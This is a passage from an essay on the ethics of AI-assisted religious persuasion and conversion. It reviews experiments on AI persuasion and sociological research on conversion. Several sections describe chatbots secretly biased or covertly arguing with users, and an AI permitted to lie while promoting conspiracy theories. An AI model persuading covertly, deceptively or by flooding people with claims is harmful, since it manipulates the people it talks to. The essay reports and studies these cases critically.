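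But being his sister does not make everything she might do acceptable. Suppose she uploads twelve years of his messages and asks the AI which approach is most likely to convert him. He wrote those messages about football and their mother's health, and the AI might infer things from them that he has never told anyone. This is profiling, even though it concerns only one person and she loves him. The AI should decline the analysis and ask her what she wants to say to him.

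The note about the mother in hospital shows the same difference. A neighbour who hears the news, brings soup and perhaps prays for her is acting out of ordinary kindness. If he enters the news in a shared app so that the next missionary can mention it at the door, he is using it to seek a conversion. Profiling therefore begins when someone gathers, infers or stores facts about a person in order to convert them, beyond what that person has chosen to share with whoever is writing to them.

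The chatbot in the fourth request crosses that line even if it starts with no data at all. A stranger who thinks he is talking to a person might say that he has lost his job, that he drinks, and that his wife doesn't know he has stopped believing. After ten conversations, his own messages could give the group a more accurate profile of him than any data company could sell it. The group can't claim that he consented to give it this information, because he thought he was confiding in a real believer.

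The number of strangers who approach a person matters too. Letting anyone make one polite approach is tolerable when each approach takes somebody an afternoon. But if a hundred groups can each send a chatbot to everyone in a city, a person could refuse politely every day and never be left alone.

An AI should not help build that chatbot. It could help the group build one that answers people who visit the group's own website, tells them it is an AI, and doesn't require a phone number. If a visitor mentions that he has lost his job, the chatbot can take that into account in its next reply, as anyone would. It should ask him before keeping that information after the conversation ends.

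## How much AI conversation changes minds

The chatbot in the fourth request would be less worrying if it rarely changed anyone's mind. Psychologists and political scientists have measured how well AI changes people's minds about policies, candidates, moral judgments and conspiracy theories. Their experiments give some idea of how talking with AI can affect a person's opinions, although the researchers were not trying to convert anyone to a religion.

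### How to read the results

In most of these experiments, participants rate how much they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign each person to talk with either an AI that argues about the statement or one that chats about something unrelated, and afterwards they ask for the rating again. The unrelated chat is a control, because some people's ratings change anyway, for instance if they answered carelessly the first time. The effect is the difference between the two groups. Some researchers ask again weeks or months later to see whether the effect lasted.

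An effect of 10 points on such a scale is an average, so it could mean that everyone moved from 40 to 50, or that one person in five moved 50 points and nobody else moved. In other experiments, participants answer a yes-or-no question, and an effect of 10 percentage points means that ten more people in every hundred gave the answer the AI argued for. The two kinds of result can't be compared directly, because someone can move from 55 to 65 on the scale without changing sides.

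### Debaters, canvassers and AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated one of ten statements about British policy, then talked for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was a person or an AI.

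The human experts were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The researchers let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with an unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
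| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The improvement was within the margin of error, so the coaching may not have helped. Among participants who initially opposed a statement, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human.

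In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some first talked with an AI and others with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. Donating is real behaviour and not just an opinion, but giving away part of a small bonus is a much smaller commitment than joining or leaving a church.

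### Covert and open persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday chatbot use. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

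On a yes-or-no question about the policy, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because a chatbot can't force users into a persuasive conversation.

Hidden persuasion can still work. The covert chatbot could try to persuade people only when economic policy came up, and most people probably don't discuss that with a chatbot very often. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly gave chatbots a liberal or conservative bias and had people discuss obscure topics with them, such as covenant marriage. A few exchanges were enough to shift opinions, but these participants had to discuss the topic, and few would have had firm views on it.

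A chatbot that discussed God only when users brought up the subject would therefore probably convert few of them. But the group in the fourth request wants one that approaches strangers and can raise the subject itself. The seeker in the fifth request also has some reason for concern. If she knows little about Islam, she is like the people who discussed covenant marriage, and a hidden bias could affect her more than it would a lifelong Muslim.

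### Why AI is persuasive

Much of this research follows from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and an AI answered those reasons. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, the 2,190 participants' belief fell by an average of 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is a relative fall, so someone who was 80% sure would end up about 64% sure. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false.

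The journal Science later published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the published analysis had not screened participants in the way the paper described. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that a reanalysis gave results of similar size and in the same direction.

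*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) is more reassuring than the reanalysis because it reports a newer experiment with new participants. Their belief in their theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after a conversation about it, but by only 1.4 points after a conversation about an unrelated topic. Of those who first thought their theory was more likely true than false, 23% ended up thinking the opposite.

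They also removed parts of the conversation one at a time to see which mattered. The AI remained about as persuasive when they told it to inform rather than persuade, when they cut its replies by half, and when they presented the conversation as a debate. But when they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 4 points, compared with about 11 before. The AI used stories, analogies and appeals to sympathy for the victims of the events in question instead.

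A single message that responded to the person's reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. So an AI may be able to change someone's mind without a conversation, and a letter it drafts for the sister or the husband could be persuasive too.

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI beats debaters because it supplies more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. They changed length and speed together, so they can't tell which mattered more.

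Stories may still matter in the longer run. In a University of Waterloo thesis, Sheen (2025) had GPT-3.5 make several kinds of argument about free trade and legal markets for kidneys. All of them worked at first, but after seven weeks only the stories still had an effect. This is one result from an old model, but it is a reason not to assume that the effect of a list of facts will last longer than that of a testimony.

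Facts may also be less useful in religious arguments. Someone who doubts the moon landing because the flag seemed to wave can learn that it had a rod along the top. An AI could supply similar facts about the age of the Gospel manuscripts or a church's finances, but those wouldn't settle whether God hears prayers.

### The cost in accuracy

The larger experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and their colleagues in 2025 involved 76,977 people, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. The changes that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. A plausible explanation is that a model made to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

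In the 2026 experiments, the average AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders.

AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They allowed the AI to lie and told it to argue either for or against the theory. It shifted belief substantially in both directions, and people who heard the case for the theory rated the AI as more informative than those who heard the case against.

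Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. The 2024 experiment suggests that this instruction weakens an honest case far less, since its AI persuaded people with claims that were almost all true. An AI helping with an argument for or against a faith should also use only accurate information.

An AI should also limit how much it says at once. Persuasion means giving people reasons they can weigh, and hardly anyone can weigh 37 claims in 14 minutes. A user who wants to overwhelm his wife's objections with facts is asking for something that might work even if most of the facts were wrong.

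These experiments also suggest that if a seeker finds an AI's case for Islam convincing, her reaction partly reflects how good the AI is at making cases. She would do well to ask it for the case against Islam too.

### Beliefs that matter more

The effects might be smaller for beliefs that people care about more than British housing policy. Some evidence comes from an election study that Lin and colleagues published in 2025, which the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. More than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale.

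That is much less than the 13 points for policies, though about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Chatbots had larger effects in similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland. The American effect may have been small because voters had already heard a great deal about both candidates. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that recent models outperformed campaign advertisements. In its experiments with 19,145 people, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

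In *Just the Facts*, even people who considered their conspiracy theory very important to their view of the world moved by 9.8 points, compared with 14.7 for everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. More religious participants weren't noticeably harder to persuade. But they were discussing conspiracy theories, so this doesn't show how they would react to an argument against their religion.

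Experiments on moral judgments come somewhat closer to religion, but the evidence is thinner. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale. In one example, a manager promotes a relative who has performed poorly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their judgment, and others with a neutral chatbot.

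When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. Ratings of the acts that people discussed with the neutral chatbot also fell by 0.2 points over those two weeks. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as lasting and even growing, but after subtracting that drop, it is about half a point both times. The study had so few participants that a larger one might find a quite different effect.

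Giving reasons may do less to persuade people on moral questions than on factual ones. In *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, participants were no more likely to accept advice on a moral dilemma when it came with a justification, whether they thought the adviser was a chatbot or a human. If people treat religious questions the same way, one-word answers like the "Christianity" that Jonathan Pokluda got from ChatGPT could influence them more than they should.

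AI may also be better at creating doubt than at strengthening conviction. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI to make people more or less sure of their political views. It made them less sure, for up to 21 days, but didn't make them more sure. If religious belief worked the same way, an AI would help the husband unsettle his wife's faith more than it would help a pastor steady a wavering member. This is a guess based on research about politics, and making a believer less sure falls far short of deconverting them.

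### What personal details add

Many people fear that AI will use personal details to persuade them. *Chatbots Win the Debate* (Bailey, 2025) describes an experiment that seems to support this fear. People debated online with either another person or GPT-4, and some debaters received their opponent's age, sex, ethnicity, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, it was more persuasive than humans in 64% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. Without them, it had no clear advantage.

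Other researchers have found much smaller effects from personalization. Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of persuasive AI and found no evidence that tailoring a message to its recipient worked much better than sending everyone the same one. Personalization also added little in Hackenburg and Tappin's experiments, and about one percentage point in the secret experiment on Reddit.

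The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The 64% figure measures how often GPT-4 beat a human, but not by how much, and a small advantage can decide many close contests. The other experiments tested the effect of personal details more directly, by comparing personalized messages with generic ones. They also included far more conversations in total, so their results deserve more weight.

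Another part comes from the word "personalized". In the conspiracy experiments, the AI responded to reasons participants had just typed, without needing to know their age or ethnicity. If the brother says he left church because of how it treated a friend, a letter that addresses this is personalized in the same sense.

So the sister who uploads twelve years of her brother's messages seriously intrudes on his privacy and may become only slightly more persuasive. This is uncertain, because these experiments used basic facts or old forum posts, and a sibling knows far more about the person.

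### Labels and warnings

Labeling a message as AI-generated mostly doesn't make people discount it. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert, even though most participants believed the label.

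PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports a similar result from conversations. Boissin and colleagues had 955 people talk with an AI and told some of them it was a human expert. Belief in conspiracies fell by similar amounts in both groups. However, only 45% of those told they were talking to an expert later described their partner as human.

Telling people they are talking with an AI might even make them easier to persuade. In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), all participants talked with an AI, but some were told it was a person. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. The topics included whether morning or evening is better for exercise, and people may well argue harder about religion.

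Telling people what the AI is trying to do seems more useful. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), showing participants the chatbot's actual instructions before the conversation reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each, while a simple label had little effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a study of 3,208 people, a short general warning that AI can be set up to persuade also helped.

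*Just the Facts* may be consistent with this, even though announcing the AI's persuasive aim made no clear difference there. Belief fell by 9.1 points with the announcement and 10.9 without it. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so it could have missed a modest protective effect.

A mission's chatbot should therefore tell people both that it is an AI and that its purpose is to convert them. It could begin with something like "I'm an AI that this church set up to encourage people to become Christians." An atheist group's chatbot should be just as open that its purpose is to persuade people to give up their religion.

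### Outside the experiment

Even large effects mostly fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The effect on conspiracy beliefs faded less, at least over two months. Perhaps people remember a fact that undermines a theory longer than an argument for a policy, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

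All these results come from people who agreed to take part in a study, usually for pay, and who read what the AI wrote because that was their task. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that to be persuaded, a person must first receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments measure only acceptance. Outside a study, a stranger who gets a message about salvation can close it.

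Very few people may want such a conversation. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a *Science* news feature, mentions second-hand that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. Even if those 73 people each moved by 13 points, the average shift across all 8,000 would be about a tenth of a point.

This may help explain why, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, there is no evidence so far of large-scale AI persuasion outside experiments. That may not matter to a missionary, who may be glad of one convert among thousands of strangers, whereas a political campaign needs to move many voters a little. The people willing to talk about God with a chatbot are also probably not a random sample, and more of them may be lonely or grieving.

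Participants also reported their own opinions, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. This is less likely to be the full explanation because the effects lasted for months. But moving a slider is easier and more private than converting, which may involve having to tell one's parents.

The persuaders in Hackenburg's experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, so the results can't show whether an AI would be better at persuading the brother than his own sister. They also can't show what happens when someone confides in the same chatbot every evening for a year. Thousands of people could use the chatbot in the fourth request that way, and a single 14-minute conversation is a poor guide to how it would affect them.

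## What is known about how people convert

There seems to be no published experiment that measured what people believed after an AI argued for or against God, or for one religion over another. Anyone who wants to know whether a chatbot could convert the brother therefore has to reason from how AI affects other opinions and how people have changed religion without it.

The results on political opinions may not carry over, since a person usually loses more by changing religion than by changing her mind about a policy. Effects differ even between beliefs that people can give up with little loss. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, talking with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points but belief in other unsupported ideas by only about 6, according to PsyPost.

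### Ties to members

In the early 1960s the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark followed a small group in the San Francisco area that was trying to win Americans over to a new Korean religion, later well known as the Unification Church, or the "Moonies". In their 1965 article *Becoming a World-Saver*, they proposed that people converted when seven conditions came together. Before meeting the group, the person is under lasting strain, tends to look for religious solutions, and thinks of himself as a seeker. He then meets the group at a turning point in his life, forms or already has a close bond with a member, has few outside ties that would hold him back, and spends a great deal of time with members. Lofland and Stark thought that without this last condition he might profess the belief but would not become an active member.

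The Lofland-Stark model of conversion came from one small group, and many people under strain never convert to anything. David Snow and Cynthia Phillips tested the model in 1980 on American converts to Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement. They found that bonds with members and intensive contact mattered most, and doubted that the model's other conditions were necessary.

Figures on Latter-day Saint missionaries in Washington State, which Stark and William Bainbridge published the same year, show a similar pattern. About one in a thousand calls at strangers' doors led to a conversion. Among people the missionaries first met in the home of a friend or relative who was already a member, about half converted. Selection explains part of this very large gap, because members invite the friends they think are interested, and the uninterested ones decline. Like the missionary at a stranger's door,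 the chatbot in the fourth request has no existing bond with the people it approaches, though it can approach any number of them. The sister already has that bond with her reader, so the fact that the letter comes from her may matter more than anything an AI adds to the text.

In the 1970s, many people blamed brainwashing for conversions to groups like Moon's. Some "deprogrammers" kidnapped members and held them until they renounced their faith. In *The making of a moonie*, the sociologist Eileen Barker (1984) examined whether recruits had chosen freely. Her questionnaires from 1978 and 1979 covered 224 British members, 217 people who attended the church's workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend, according to BRIN, a catalogue of British religious statistics.

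The workshops look manipulative in some respects. Members showered guests with compliments and never left them alone, according to The Spectator's (1984) review of the book. In San Francisco they gave Barker a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". But only 10% of those who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and only 4% were full-time members two years later. This makes irresistible mind control unlikely, particularly since people who give up a weekend for a workshop are already more interested than most. It doesn't show that the few who stayed had chosen freely, or that the compliments were honest.

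A chatbot could easily give a newcomer constant attention and compliments, but not a house full of people who expect them at dinner. Nobody knows whether a bond with a chatbot would contribute to conversion in the way Lofland and Stark thought a bond with a member did.

### Who leaves and who joins

Most people who change religion never attend such a workshop. *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025) reports that 35% of US adults have moved away from the religious identity they grew up with. *How much ‘religious switching’ is there in the U.S.?* (Pew Research Center, 2025) puts their number at about 90 million.

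Far more adults have left religion than entered it. About 20% of all adults grew up in a religion and now have none, while 3% made the opposite move and 10% switched from one religion to another. The Washington Times (2025), citing another Pew study, reported a greater imbalance in Germany, where nearly 20 adults have left Christianity for every one who joined after childhood.

These figures record what people call themselves. A Catholic who becomes a Protestant counts as having switched, but a Methodist who becomes a Baptist doesn't, and neither does a Catholic who stops believing in God but still identifies as Catholic. Pew Research Center (2025) avoids the word "conversion" partly because many of these changes involve no ritual.

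Of Americans who have changed religion, 85% did so by age 30 and 46% did so as children or teenagers. Among those who went from a religion to none, 53% had left before they turned 18. An AI company that wrote its rules with only adults in mind would therefore miss the age at which many of these changes happen.

When Alper and colleagues asked people why they had left their childhood religion, 46% said that no longer believing its teachings was a very or extremely important reason. Gradually drifting away was as important to 38%, and so was religion not having mattered in their lives. Of those who had joined another religion, 48% felt called to it. These answers may not mean that doctrine matters more than Lofland and Stark thought, because the list of reasons had no entry for a friend's influence or for an argument somebody had made to them, although people could add their own reasons. Someone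 who left at 17 may also remember the doubt better than the friend who encouraged it. And leaving may depend less on new friends than joining does, since a person can drift out of a church without having another group to join.

The husband in the second request should not expect too much from his arguments. Among Americans raised in a religion, 84% of those who remember the experience as mostly positive still belong to it, while 69% of those who remember it as mostly negative now have no religion. Alper and colleagues point out that people who leave may come to remember their childhood less fondly, so bad memories could be a result of leaving as well as a cause.

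### A randomized trial in the Philippines

Surveys can't easily separate the effect of preaching from the effect of who chooses to listen. *Randomizing Religion* (Bryan, Choi and Karlan, 2018) separated the two in a study of very poor households in the Philippines. The researchers worked with International Care Ministries, an evangelical anti-poverty organization. Its Transform course normally consists of 15 weekly meetings, each with half an hour on Christian values, half an hour on health and half an hour on earning a living.

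The organization recruited 160 pastors. Each picked two communities where they did not yet work and listed the poorest households. The researchers randomly divided the 320 communities, with 7,999 households, into four equal groups. One group got the whole course, one got only the health and livelihood lessons, one got only the values lessons, and one got nothing. The values lessons taught that people have great worth as God's creation but have rebelled against him, and that only faith in Jesus saves them. They also taught that people should, out of gratitude, work hard, save money, and stop gambling and drinking.

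About six months after the course ended, interviewers from a separate research organization visited the households without mentioning the ministry. People invited to the values lessons scored 0.08 to 0.13 standard deviations higher on three measures of religiosity. An increase of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. These averages include people who were invited but never came. The effect was clearer where the pastor taught values alone than where the lessons came with help on health and income, so the results don't suggest that practical aid made the preaching more persuasive.

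People may exaggerate their faith to an interviewer, so the researchers also asked about it indirectly. They read some respondents a list of harmless statements and others the same list plus a statement about having made a personal commitment to Jesus Christ. Respondents said only how many statements were true, so most could admit to having made no commitment without the interviewer knowing. Comparing the two groups' average counts gave an estimate of the share with such a commitment that was 26 percentage points lower than when interviewers asked directly. The exaggeration was not noticeably greater among people who had been offered the values lessons, which suggests that it doesn't explain the lessons' apparent effect on religiosity. But the indirect method was too imprecise to confirm that religiosity had risen.

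The lessons also seemed to raise household income by 9.2%, or about $8.60 a month. Bryan and colleagues suspect that income rose because people persevered more in their work, as the lessons encouraged. But the households did not measurably spend more, work longer hours, eat better or feel more satisfied with life. They also ranked themselves slightly lower than before relative to others in their community.

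Thirty months after the course, the difference in religiosity had disappeared. The difference in income across all the groups had also disappeared, although households that got only the values lessons showed some signs of being better off than those that got nothing. A later survey of the pastors found little sign that they had gone on to preach in the comparison communities, which would have hidden a lasting effect.

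The fervour faded, but some changes of membership lasted. People invited to the values lessons were still 3.6 percentage points less likely to call themselves Catholic, in a population that was about 70% Catholic. They were also 2.3 points more likely to call themselves Protestant, though this could be due to chance. Perhaps those who changed had joined a congregation that would notice if they stopped coming, but the trial can't show this.

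It also provides little evidence about converting atheists. Only about 2% of the people interviewed described themselves as not religious at all, and the pastors presumably picked places where they expected a welcome. The lessons mostly strengthened or redirected a faith people already had.

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen to 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months. If those ratings had a standard deviation of about 25 points, which is a guess, that is roughly 0.08 standard deviations, at the bottom of the range for the pastors' lessons at six months. A 14-minute chat is much cheaper than 15 meetings with a pastor, but the experiments measured policy opinions, so they don't show that a chat could change someone's faith as much.

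### Robot preachers and AI advisers

A pastor may persuade people partly because he has arranged his own life around what he teaches. Some researchers on cultural evolution argue that people learn most readily from those who act in ways that would be against their interests if they didn't believe what they say. Someone who says a strange mushroom is safe is more convincing if he eats it. An AI has nothing it could sacrifice in the way a celibate priest does for his religion.

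Jackson, Yam and colleagues tested this idea in three studies in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023). The first took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar gives sermons. The researchers paid 398 visitors 1,000 yen each for answering a survey and invited them to donate some of it to the temple. Of those who had just heard a human preacher, 80% gave something, compared with 68% of those who had heard Mindar. But the researchers had not randomly assigned visitors to a preacher, and the two sermons differed. Mindar's listeners were also much less likely to believe in God, though the gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

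The second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, is stronger. A robot and a human delivered the same sermon on different days, which the researchers chose at random. The 239 participants donated roughly a quarter less after hearing the robot, and fewer agreed to hand out flyers for the temple. They also found the robot and the temple less credible. But the study lasted only about two weeks, so a few unusual days could have affected the result.

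In the third study, 274 people, nearly all of them Christians, read the same sermon online. Some believed an AI had written it and others believed a preacher had, but Jackson was the author. They imagined hearing it in their own place of worship and rated how committed they would feel. The average was 5.4 out of 10 among those who believed an AI had written it and 6.4 among those who believed a preacher had.

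None of the three studies included people who heard no sermon. They show that a robot or AI inspired less commitment than a human preacher did, but not that it "undermines" commitment. A robot's sermon might still inspire more commitment than no sermon, and that is the relevant comparison for a mission with no preacher to send. The studies also predate the chatbots that people now talk to every day, and listeners can't ask a sermon about their own doubts.

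*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* uses data on more than 3 million people to link exposure to robots and AI with falling religiosity across countries, metropolitan regions and individuals. Most of that evidence is correlational, and growing up around industrial robots is very different from listening to a robot give a sermon.

However, religious people don't seem to avoid AI when they want advice. Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 695 US adults for *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (2026) and found that those who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlation was about 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it remained after adjusting for age, education, income and politics. This seems to be mainly because religious people seek moral advice more often in general, including from friends and family.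 They were also somewhat more likely to see chatbots as moral authorities.

This is compatible with the robot studies, since a woman may want her priest to believe what he preaches and still ask ChatGPT whether to forgive her sister. But it means that AI could influence believers more through ordinary advice than through sermons, and they may not expect anyone to change their religion when they ask for advice.

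### From a small shift to a conversion

Since nobody has measured how far AI shifts religious belief, a calculation with invented numbers can at least show how much depends on the size of the shift. Suppose a million people rate their belief in some religion from 0 to 100. Their ratings follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 25. Anyone above 80 is a candidate for conversion. If an AI raises everyone's rating by *s* points, the share above the line is

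1 − Φ((80 − 20 − *s*) / 25)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

| Shift in everyone's rating | People above 80, per million | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,200 | – |
| 1 point | 9,140 | 940 |
| 10 points | 22,750 | 14,550 |

Here, an average shift of one point moves 940 more people over the line, though it would look negligible in an experiment. A ten-point shift moves about fifteen times as many, because more people have ratings closer to the mean. The same arithmetic applies to deconversion. If a million believers had a mean rating of 80 and the line were at 20, lowering every rating by one point would move another 940 people below it.

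The calculation assumes a normal distribution, which with these numbers puts about a fifth of people below zero. That is impossible on this scale, and the result depends on how many people are actually in the high 70s. The calculation also assumes that all million people have the conversation and move by the same amount. If instead one person in fifty, chosen at random, moved 50 points, the average change would still be one point, and about 6,700 people would cross the line. If only people with ratings near zero moved, and only by a few points, nobody would cross.

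The shift would also have to last. If a 10-point effect faded in the same proportion as the AI's effect on policy opinions did, only about 1,400 of the 14,550 would still be above the line some months later.

A person can cross the threshold without having converted. Moving from 79 to 81 may not change their religious practice, and the Philippine interviews show how readily people overstate their commitment. The threshold also misses some converts, such as a man who joins his fiancée's church with a rating of 30.

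## What changes when an AI writes or speaks

The sister could write to her brother by hand, and nobody would have good reason to object. If it is wrong for an AI to draft the letter, the problem must come from something the AI adds. It might make it unclear who is responsible for the words, reach far more people than she could, argue better than her brother can, or describe a faith it has never lived.

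### Who answers for the words

The simplest defence of AI help is that an AI is a tool. On this view, an AI that drafts a letter is no more to blame for its contents than a printing press is for the tracts it prints, so only the person who requested the letter is responsible for what it says. The Lausanne Movement, a worldwide evangelical network, holds a similar view of machines. According to Christian Today's *Evangelicals consider AI's role in the Great Commission*, the movement wrote in a report that "we can never assign moral agency to machines" and that people must take responsibility for the technologies they use and share.

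The weak premise is that an AI is like a press. A press copies words somebody has already chosen, but the sister may type two lines and get back a page in which the AI has chosen whether to open with their childhood, the choir or the resurrection. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) draws a related distinction about people who get their own beliefs from chatbots. Human testimony can pass on a belief that someone already holds, but a chatbot generates or frames a claim in a way the user wouldn't have arrived at alone. The sister could therefore send her brother an argument she had never heard before.

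If a human ghostwriter chose the arguments a woman used to convert others, he would share responsibility for them. If he slipped in a false story about a miraculous cure, he would still be partly to blame even though she signed the text. When an AI chooses the arguments, staff at the company that trained it can be partly responsible, because they influenced which arguments it tends to produce. This is true even if the AI is only a tool and has no moral agency.

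Sharing responsibility for a letter means more people have to answer for it if it's wrong, but it doesn't make the letter wrong. The sister takes on most of the responsibility when she reads the draft, cuts what she doesn't believe and signs the rest.

In the fourth request, the group approves instructions for the chatbot, but nobody reads its messages before they go out to thousands of strangers. Suppose the chatbot tells a man with diabetes that he can stop taking insulin if he has faith. The group can't excuse itself by saying it didn't write that, because it chose to send messages without reading them.

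### Millions of conversations

The argument from scale has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A missionary can hold a few serious conversations a day, while one AI system can hold millions.
2. Conduct that is harmless when a few people do it can do harm when it happens millions of times.
3. So an AI may do harm by proselytizing in a way that would be harmless for a missionary.

The first premise is plainly true. The second is true of only some conduct, so anyone who relies on it has to say what the harm is. One possible harm is the nuisance of hearing from a hundred groups. Another is that one religion might gain a huge advantage over the rest.

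The usual reply to the worry about advantage is that every group gains the same tool. This reply has some merit because human missionaries are very unevenly spread across groups. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has 87,000. If each held five conversations a day, they would hold 435,000 in total. If an AI conversation cost five cents, a tiny sect could match that number for about $22,000 a day. Both the five conversations and the five cents are invented figures, but a sect without missionaries could not have come close before.

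However, a large church can buy chatbot conversations too, and more of them. When a group's reach depends on money rather than volunteers, a sect with one rich donor could outdo a religion with millions of poor members. The group that holds the most conversations can also improve its chatbot fastest, because each conversation gives it evidence about which openings keep people talking. Equal access to a technology has not always led to equal use. In the 1520s both sides of the German Reformation had printing presses, but Protestants published far more pamphlets than Catholics.

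Some groups have little use for an AI that helps win converts. The Druze, for example, accept no converts, so they could lose members to other groups' chatbots but not gain any with their own. They could build a chatbot to answer young members' doubts, but at best it would keep their numbers from falling.

AI also may not work equally well for every religion. The National (2023) recalled that when Stanford researchers gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the words "Two Muslims walked into a", it continued with a story in which they opened fire at a cartoon contest in Texas. The founders of several Islamic chatbots wanted to present their religion accurately, and one of them, Fardeem Munir of HadithGPT, thought the online world was still largely Islamophobic. GPT-3 is long out of date, but Guingrich and colleagues point out that most people who use chatbots rely on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude,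 so a change to one of these models could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction. A mosque and a church that build on the same model will both inherit any bias it has, which may suit one of them better than the other.

Equal money, data and models would make the contest fair to the groups trying to win converts, but would not help the people they contact. A widow could still have to deal with messages from ten religions in one week.

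The scale argument hardly affects the first request. A million sisters may ask for letters, but each is writing to one man she has known all her life. The main danger is that they all get much the same letter, which an AI will mostly avoid if it asks each sister what she wants to say.

### A better arguer than the recipient

In the experiments on British policy, AI changed more minds than champion debaters did. Someone could object that persuasion is fair only if the recipient has a real chance of answering, and that using an AI to persuade people is therefore unfair because few of them have that chance against it.

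The premise that it is unfair to argue better than one's readers is too strong. C. S. Lewis argued better than nearly all his readers, and so did Bertrand Russell when he explained why he was not a Christian, but few people think either man wronged his readers by doing so. A reader who can't refute an argument can still put the book down. The writer's skill may also just have made a good reason easier to understand.

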